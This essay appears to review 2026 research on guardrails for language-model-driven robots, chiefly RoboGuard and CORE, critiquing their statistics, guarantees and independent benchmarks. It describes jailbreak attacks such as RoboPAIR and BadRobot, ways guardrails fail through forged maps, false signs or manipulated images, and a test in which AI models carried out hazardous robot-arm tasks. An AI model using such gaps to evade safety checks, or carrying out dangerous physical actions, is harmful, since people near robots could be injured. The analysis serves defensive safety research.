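The project page for *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026) summarises the result as a fall from 92 per cent to under 3. That is accurate for attacks prepared without access to RoboGuard, but the adaptive attack with the fullest access succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time. The difference between 2.3 and 5.2 per cent is about five successes against eleven, which could be chance. Still, the rate rose with each increase in access, and the attacker had only five rounds to improve its prompts.

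The robot also completed every safe task, such as finding a lost computer or counting chairs, but none of those tasks required it to approach a person. A supplementary test did include such tasks. In it, a disaster-response robot had to assess people at the scene, and it completed all of these tasks too. However, the designers replaced the rules on privacy and harm for that test with one against obstructing first responders. The results therefore do not show how often the rule "do not harm anyone" would keep a robot from useful work among people.

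RoboGuard resisted attacks better when its trusted model reasoned step by step before writing its formulas. In the office-building simulations, RoboPAIR succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time against the full system and 12.8 per cent of the time without this reasoning. Making the model's output more random did not change the rate for the full system, but raised the rate without reasoning to 25.7 per cent.

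### Thirty-five attacks on a real robot

The researchers then ran the planner and RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal and tried five wordings of each harmful behaviour. RoboPAIR succeeded in every attempt without RoboGuard and in none of the 35 attempts with it.

Zero successes in 35 attempts does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attack had an 8.2 per cent chance of success, 35 failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, because

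$$(1-0.082)^{35}\approx0.05.$$

None of the 35 attacks on the real robot succeeded, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level this is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 8 per cent. If the true rate were 2.3 per cent, as in the simulations, all 35 attacks would fail 44 per cent of the time. Ravichandran and colleagues write that RoboGuard stopped attacks better on the real robot than in simulation, and suggest that the simulated scenes were harder, but the numbers are too small to show any difference. The 35 attempts were also variations on seven behaviours, so they carry less information than 35 unrelated attacks would.

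Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, list RoboGuard among the checks that can stand in for physical trials, which take robot time. They argue that trustworthy evidence about how programs behave in the physical world is increasingly the bottleneck.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output of RoboGuard's second stage satisfies the inferred rules, whatever the planner proposes. The guarantee holds even if the planner has been jailbroken, because an automaton enforces the rules.

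The theorem does not cover the first stage, in which a language model interprets the rules, and the authors attribute the successful attacks to errors in that stage. Some situations required complicated rules about timing, and others required recognizing that an ordinary object, such as a hammer, could be used as a weapon. The attack success rates in the table therefore estimate how often the first stage fails.

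In the proof, the rules are also described as "co-safe", which means that a finite stretch of behaviour can be enough to guarantee that the robot has kept them, whatever it does next. "Never go to the office" is not co-safe, because the robot could always break it later. The check still makes sense for a finite plan, but approval covers the robot's behaviour only until the plan ends.

A sensible rule can also fail to serve its purpose, because the basic statements describe commands and not the robot's position. In the example above, the plan "goto(store room)" breaks neither part of the formula, although the only route runs through the office. The navigation software chooses the route, and the automaton doesn't check it. The doorway rule, which follows a pattern that the designers give the trusted model as an example, has a similar gap because any other command satisfies it, including the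 one the planner uses to report its answer. A robot could drive to the doorway, report that it had finished and stay there. The trusted model might prevent both problems by writing more careful rules, and ordinary obstacle avoidance might prevent a collision, but the theorem guarantees neither.

These safeguards assume that the map is right. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised world model would cause safety failures. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that discusses RoboGuard, points out that even a perfect plan checker gives false assurance if someone has forged the information it checks. Keeping the user's words away from the trusted model does not prevent this, because that model has to read the map. RoboGuard also uses the same map as the planner it checks. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends that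 a safety monitor not share a world model with the system it monitors, because one error can then mislead both.

### What happens to a rejected plan

Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard follows the user's preferences as far as safety allows, but the algorithm in the paper is cruder. It returns the plan unchanged if the automaton accepts it, and otherwise returns the formula $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ itself.

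Suppose a user asks the robot to check the hall for water, look at the doorway, count the chairs in the office and return to the hall, and only the office visit breaks a rule. RoboGuard's algorithm discards all four steps and leaves a formula that allows many plans, including one in which the robot stays where it is. A method that kept as much of the request as possible would drop only the office visit.

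RoboGuard's algorithm adapts an earlier method for planning with conflicting rules of different priority, and simplifies it by treating the whole plan as a single rule. With that simplification, the paper's claim is correct, since the user gets the entire plan if all of it is safe and none of it otherwise. Huang and colleagues say RoboGuard repairs unsafe plans, but the published steps don't include any repair.

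This drawback matters when an ordinary user makes a mostly harmless request, but not when the plan comes from an attacker. The experiments could not measure it because every task was either harmful or entirely safe. A robot could recover by asking the planner to try again, though the algorithm does not specify this.

### Independent tests

RoboGuard did much worse in two benchmarks that other groups published in 2026. In *RoboJailBench*, Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) paired harmful and harmless instructions with pictures of robots' surroundings and asked a Gemini robotics model to accept or refuse each one. On their own set of 90 pictures, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 81 to 31 per cent. One of the BadRobot attacks, which describes a harmful act in innocent terms, succeeded 94 per cent of the time with or without RoboGuard. On five other sets of pictures, RoboGuard lowered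 RoboPAIR's success rate by 1 to 25 percentage points and had no effect on that BadRobot attack. A simple safety prompt, with no formal checking, did about as well overall.

Yeke and colleagues traced part of the problem to the translation of instructions into plans, which sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently". A plan made of commands like goto and inspect can specify where a robot will go, but not how roughly it will behave there.

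Their test is not a clean replication, because they had to supply maps and rules for scenes that came with neither. On the set of 90 pictures, the robotics model also accepted all the harmless instructions with RoboGuard attached, compared with 93 per cent without it. A component that only blocks plans should not raise that figure, so the adapted version probably changed something else.

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails in a simulated home, which is closer to RoboGuard's intended use because the robot's actions have consequences. They ran five attacks based on 300 unsafe instructions. With a GPT-4o planner, RoboGuard reduced the share of attacks that ended in actual harm from 47.7 to 23.9 per cent. The table shows results, in per cent, for four of the six guardrails they tested, with the open model DeepSeek-V3.2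 as planner.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks that caused harm | Attacks in which it never intervened | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | The request | 17.7 | 40.3 | 2.7 |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 23.7 | 92.7 | 3.3 |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 31.6 | 79.9 | 3.7 |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 15.1 | 22.5 | 74.9 |

RoboGuard's low rate of false alarms is consistent with the Penn results, but its defence against attacks is harder to interpret. With GPT-4o, it intervened in only 18 per cent of attacks, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points, more than those interventions could explain even if each had prevented a harm. Wang and colleagues say the version they tested sends rejected plans back to the planner, which then finds a safer one. That would explain the gap only if they counted these cases as attacks without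 an intervention, contrary to their own definition.

The household setting probably accounts for some of the difference from Penn's 2.3 per cent. The simulated robot had 17 skills and could start fires or poison someone, whereas Penn's robot could do little more than drive, look and report.

RoboGuard was also slow. Ravichandran and colleagues had found that each check used one model query and about 4,300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while an attacker needed 15 queries. Wang and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, RoboGuard added 7.6 seconds to an average safe task, making it take 2.8 times as long as without a guardrail. With DeepSeek, tasks took 15 times as long.

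### Safe plans that are still wrong

Even a correct plan can go wrong in execution. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) class RoboGuard as a check on decisions. They say such checks cannot guarantee physical safety and often assume that the rules are complete and correct. A filter on the robot's movements can prevent a collision but cannot detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, so Kim and colleagues want both kinds of check. Ravichandran and colleagues accept part of this criticism, noting that linear temporal logic may not suit cases where safety depends on the dynamics of movement. The group's later system, CORE, takes those dynamics into account.

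Chepuri and Srivastava raise a different objection, that an attacker can take over a robot's mission without breaking any safety rule. In their example, a user sends a delivery robot to Room 101, but a false sign redirects it to Room 103. The robot drives safely but delivers the package to the wrong room.

RoboGuard cannot easily handle this case, because its trusted model isn't given the user's request. This protects the model from jailbreaks, but it also means the model has no information about which room the user chose. Chepuri and Srivastava propose a second check, which compares each action with a digitally signed description of the mission. In 240 preliminary trials with two language models as planners, the planners followed the attacker's change of mission 109 times, and the second check blocked all 109 resulting actions.

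## CORE and the case for safety that depends on context

RoboGuard checks plans against a map, so the map has to be accurate. In February 2026 the Penn group released CORE, which infers safety rules from camera images while the robot is moving and enforces them directly on its movements. Two months later, in *Science Robotics*, the group and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Oxford and elsewhere set out the general case for safety that depends on context.

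### Why refusing is not enough

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, argue that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough for robots, because an action that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another. Pappas told Penn Engineering that robots need "the judgment to recognize when a reasonable request becomes dangerous". Barez, a co-author, points out in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that the tilt of the kettle and the flow of the water are the same whether a robot pours hot water into a mug or over someone's hand. A filter that examines only the request, or only the motion, therefore can't distinguish the safe action from the dangerous one.

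A test from September 2026 supports the argument. Robocurve gave three AI models control of real robot arms and asked them, without any jailbreak, to carry out five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 safety refusals in 300 trials. Claude Fable 5.1 made 20 of them, all when told to stab a baby doll. It refused none of the other 80 instructions, where the danger came from pressure, electricity, batteries or chemicals. GPT-6 Astra refused twice in 100 trials.

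The test had only five scenes, each with one wording. Refusals also seem to depend on the software around the model. Astra completed the doll task in 17 of Robocurve's 20 trials but refused most of the time when *Inspect Robots* (2026) repeated the task a month later.

Robey and colleagues want three lines of defence: explicit written rules for the model, checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes information about safety. "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end," Hassani said. CORE is one of the checks. There is some evidence for the rules and the training. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), automatic amendments to a set of written rules raised a model's agreement with the desired answers from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* reports that models trained to reason about a particular robot's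 limits achieved the best results so far on tests of whether models respect such limits.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, helped fund both CORE and the *Science Robotics* paper. An Army Research Laboratory programme, the National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving also helped fund both.

### From a camera image to safe ground

In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) designed CORE for a mobile robot that enters a building without a map. The robot has a colour and depth camera and a general instruction, such as to follow pedestrian social norms.

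A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, examines the camera image. It first explains what matters for safety in the scene, then lists safe and unsafe regions using four relations:

- "on" a surface, such as a floor or a lawn
- "near" a solid object that the robot could hit
- "around" a hazard or a person, where the robot should keep its distance
- "between" objects that together close off an area, such as a line of traffic cones

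In a corridor with a wet-floor sign, the model might list "on the floor" as safe and "around the sign" as unsafe. Its instructions explain when each relation applies but do not mention particular objects, such as wet-floor signs or cones.

Segmentation software then finds each object's pixels. For "around" it widens the object's outline, and for "between" it fills in the space the objects enclose. CORE subtracts the unsafe pixels from the safe ones and uses the depth readings to place the result on a floor grid of 20-centimetre squares. It keeps a running count of safe and unsafe readings for each square, and the robot may enter a square if at least half of its readings are safe.

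This design has two weaknesses. CORE widens outlines by a fixed number of pixels, so the sideways margin is more than twice as wide for an object 7 metres away as for one at 3 metres. The running count also makes the map slow to change. If a square has 40 safe readings and someone then stands on it, CORE needs more than 40 unsafe readings to close it. Ravichandran and colleagues leave environments that change over time to future work.

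### The control barrier function

Once CORE has a map of safe ground, it has to keep the robot there. Let $h(x)$ be the distance from the robot's position $x$ to the nearest edge of the safe region, counted as negative outside the region. CORE uses $h$ as a control barrier function, which is non-negative in safe states and limits how fast a controller may approach the boundary. If the robot moves according to $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command to its motors, the command must satisfy

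$$\langle\nabla h(x),\,f(x)+g(x)u\rangle\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the rate of change of the distance to the edge, so it is negative when the robot is approaching. The function $\alpha$ increases with distance and is zero at the edge. CORE uses $\alpha(h)=0.25h$, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. A robot may therefore approach at no more than 0.5 m/s when it is 2 m from the edge, and 0.1 m/s when it is 0.4 m away. If it starts 2 m away and always approaches at the maximum allowed speed, it will be 0.74 m from the edge after four seconds and will never reach it.

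The robot's ordinary navigation software proposes a command $u_{\text{nom}}$. Ten times a second, CORE looks for the closest command that satisfies the condition:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\nabla h(x),f(x)+g(x)u\rangle\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

Suppose the robot is 0.4 m from the edge and the navigation software wants to move 0.3 m/s towards it and 0.3 m/s along it. CORE cuts the approach to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways motion alone. RoboGuard, by contrast, rejects a whole plan for one bad step. (The paper's formula for $\nabla h$ is right only inside the safe region. Outside, the sign should be reversed, or the rule would push the robot further from safety.)

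### Tests in simulation and on a robot dog

Ravichandran and colleagues built 12 tasks in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area, and ran each five times. In six tasks, the navigation software directed the robot somewhere it should not go: past a line of cones, close to a working forklift, up to a wet-floor sign, too near a person, over a kerb or across a lawn. The other six tasks were safe, so CORE was not supposed to interfere. The table gives the percentage of trials that each method handled correctly.

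| Method | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CORE's controls, with the correct rules supplied | 100 | 96.6 |
| CORE | 96.6 | 93.3 |
| CORE's controls, with rules fixed beforehand | 93.3 | 16.6 |
| Obstacle avoidance alone | 100 | 0 |

CORE did almost as well as a version given the correct rules for each place, falling short by one trial in 30 on the unsafe tasks. The comparison with fixed rules is less informative because a language model wrote those rules without seeing the site, which made them a poor substitute for what a designer who knew the building might write. Obstacle avoidance was bound to fail because the researchers chose unsafe tasks for which it would not be enough.

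CORE failed in three of the 60 trials. In two of them, the vision-language model did not identify a hazard in time. During one hospital trial, it listed a bin and a table but missed the wet-floor sign, which was visible in the image. It found the sign in the other four trials of the same task. In the third failure, noise in the depth readings produced a false obstacle, and the robot could not finish a safe task.

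The researchers then ran CORE on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, failing twice on safe tasks and twice on unsafe ones. One failure came from an overcautious rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, CORE either did not detect an object correctly or put a restriction in the wrong place.

The control barrier function caused none of the failures in either set of tests. RoboGuard similarly made errors in interpreting the rules but none in enforcing them. CORE has another possible source of error because it must also locate each hazard on the floor.

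### What the 90 per cent guarantee covers

The barrier can keep the robot away from an unsafe region only if CORE has detected that region. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore prove a limit on how often the robot will enter one that CORE has missed. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest undetected unsafe region, and define a risk score

$$\frac{c}{r+\ell},$$

where $c$ and $\ell$ are positive constants. The score rises as the robot gets closer and reaches $c/\ell$ when it arrives. Suppose the robot moves slowly enough, compared with the rate at which new observations come in, to keep the expected score at or below

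$$\frac{c(\delta-\gamma)}{\ell}.$$

A quantity that is never negative and averages a tenth of some level can be at or above that level at most a tenth of the time. Ville's inequality extends this from a single moment to a whole journey, provided the score does not tend to rise. The probability of entering an undetected unsafe region is then at most $\delta-\gamma$. The remaining $\gamma$ covers settings in which the vision-language model's usual detection rate does not hold, all of which the proof counts as failures, so the total risk is at most $\delta$.

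To calculate a guarantee from the theorem, the researchers tested the model on 100 images from their experiments. It described the unsafe regions correctly 85 per cent of the time, and they used 75 per cent as a cautious estimate. They assumed that the robot has 4 m in which to notice a hazard, moves at 0.35 m/s and gets a new answer from the model about every three seconds. The robot therefore gets three answers within that distance, and under these assumptions the theorem guarantees that at least 90 per cent of journeys will be safe.

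The same paper reports an average delay of 4.1 seconds for this model. The robot travels 1.4 m in that time, so it gets only two full looks in 4 m. If each look independently has a 25 per cent chance of missing the hazard, the chance that both miss it is 6.3 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for three looks.

A smaller version of the model runs in 2.2 seconds but describes only 67 per cent of unsafe regions correctly. Two passes with the smaller model would miss 11 per cent of hazards if their errors were independent, compared with 15 per cent for one slower pass with the larger model. Ravichandran and colleagues used the larger model and left this tradeoff for later work.

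Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a sign that is hard to recognise now will probably still be hard to recognise four seconds later. The theorem's $\gamma$ is meant to account for this dependence. The main text allocates a third of the permitted risk to $\gamma$, but the calculation in the appendix sets $\gamma$ to zero, an assumption the authors describe as not conservative. If all the misses came from particular settings in which the model always fails, the guarantee would drop to 75 per cent.

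CORE must also detect a hazard before the robot enters it. The system discards measurements closer than 3 m, because nearby objects block the camera's view of the scene, and those beyond 7 m, where depth estimates are poor. A hazard visible from 7 m away stays in the usable range for 4 m of travel, but one that comes into view around a corner at 4 m stays in it for only 1 m, which is enough for about one observation. If a person stepped out of a doorway 2 m ahead, CORE would not add them to its map, so a separate collision sensor would have to stop the robot.

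The simulation result of 93.3 per cent is consistent with the guarantee, but it comes from six unsafe scenes in the same environments that supplied the calibration images. Even where the guarantee holds, it allows one unsafe trip in ten, so a robot that made 50 trips a day could enter an unsafe region on five of them. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day even at 99 per cent reliability.

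None of these tests involved deliberately manipulated images or altered signs. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the goals in their unsafe tasks as "adversarially placed", but they mean only that they chose destinations that would lead the robot into trouble. The guarantee does not cover such manipulation either, because it relies on a detection rate measured on ordinary images. An attacker would look for the images on which the model fails, just as an attacker can find the rare perturbations that the group's probabilistically robust classifiers were allowed to get wrong.

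### Separate checks or safer models

CORE and RoboGuard both leave the robot's main model unchanged and add a check outside it. Kim and colleagues, who work independently of the Penn group, argue that such checks are necessary because any model, however well trained, will eventually encounter a situation that its training did not cover. Without a check between the model and the motors, nothing can stop the resulting action.

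They also want the two gates to work together. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop, still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues would instead widen the zone around the child from 0.3 m to 1 m and let the robot go around. CORE similarly turns a judgement about a scene into a region that the controller must avoid.

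However, Kim and colleagues say that a guardrail should be independent of the model it monitors, and concede that this is difficult when both are foundation models, since they may have learned from the same data and make the same mistakes. Barez wants safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. CORE only partly meets that standard because its barrier, though independent of the navigation software, relies on the vision-language model to notice the person.

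The alternative is to build safety into the model. This is most attractive for vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. They don't have to produce a written plan, so RoboGuard may have nothing to check. CORE could still limit where such a robot goes, but it cannot assess what the robot's arms are doing, so it could not handle Pappas's example of the hot water.

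SafeVLA, a leading method of this kind, trains a model to do its task as well as possible while keeping the expected cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit (*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026). Robey's DALE algorithm imposed a similar limit on an image classifier's errors. *VLSA* (2025) instead adds a separate safety layer, arguing that retraining is expensive and that a limit on average cost still permits individual violations.

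*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) tries to improve the training by adding a second network, which learns to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. Training rewards only progress on the task when the robot can stay safe, and only a return to safety when it can't. Across five navigation and manipulation environments, this method reduced the cost of unsafe behaviour by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA, and raised the task success rate by 13 percentage points.

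ShieldVLA also relies on a vision-language model to judge safety, but only during training. The finished robot does not have to wait four seconds for an answer, though it may have been trained on mistaken judgments. Tayal and Nambi offer no guarantee, only measured results, because the second network's estimates can be wrong. Kim and colleagues also cite findings by the Penn group and its collaborators that vision-language-action models are vulnerable to attack.

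*The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), from a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, argues more broadly for working on the models themselves. The institute says that safeguards designed for chatbots may no longer work after the changes in architecture and training that turn a language model into a robot controller. It wants more researchers to study how these models represent things such as fragile objects and nearby people. Developers are already training models to handle some of these situations. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the company's model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear.

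The *Science Robotics* paper includes both approaches, outside checks and safety training, among its lines of defence. *LEASH* (2026) offers some evidence for combining defences, though it does not retrain the models. It adds safety gates and a shared set of safety rules to existing robot planners. In tests on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, the combination made every planner safer without lowering its success rate. The tests also showed a gap between simulated and physical results that was related to the presence of people.
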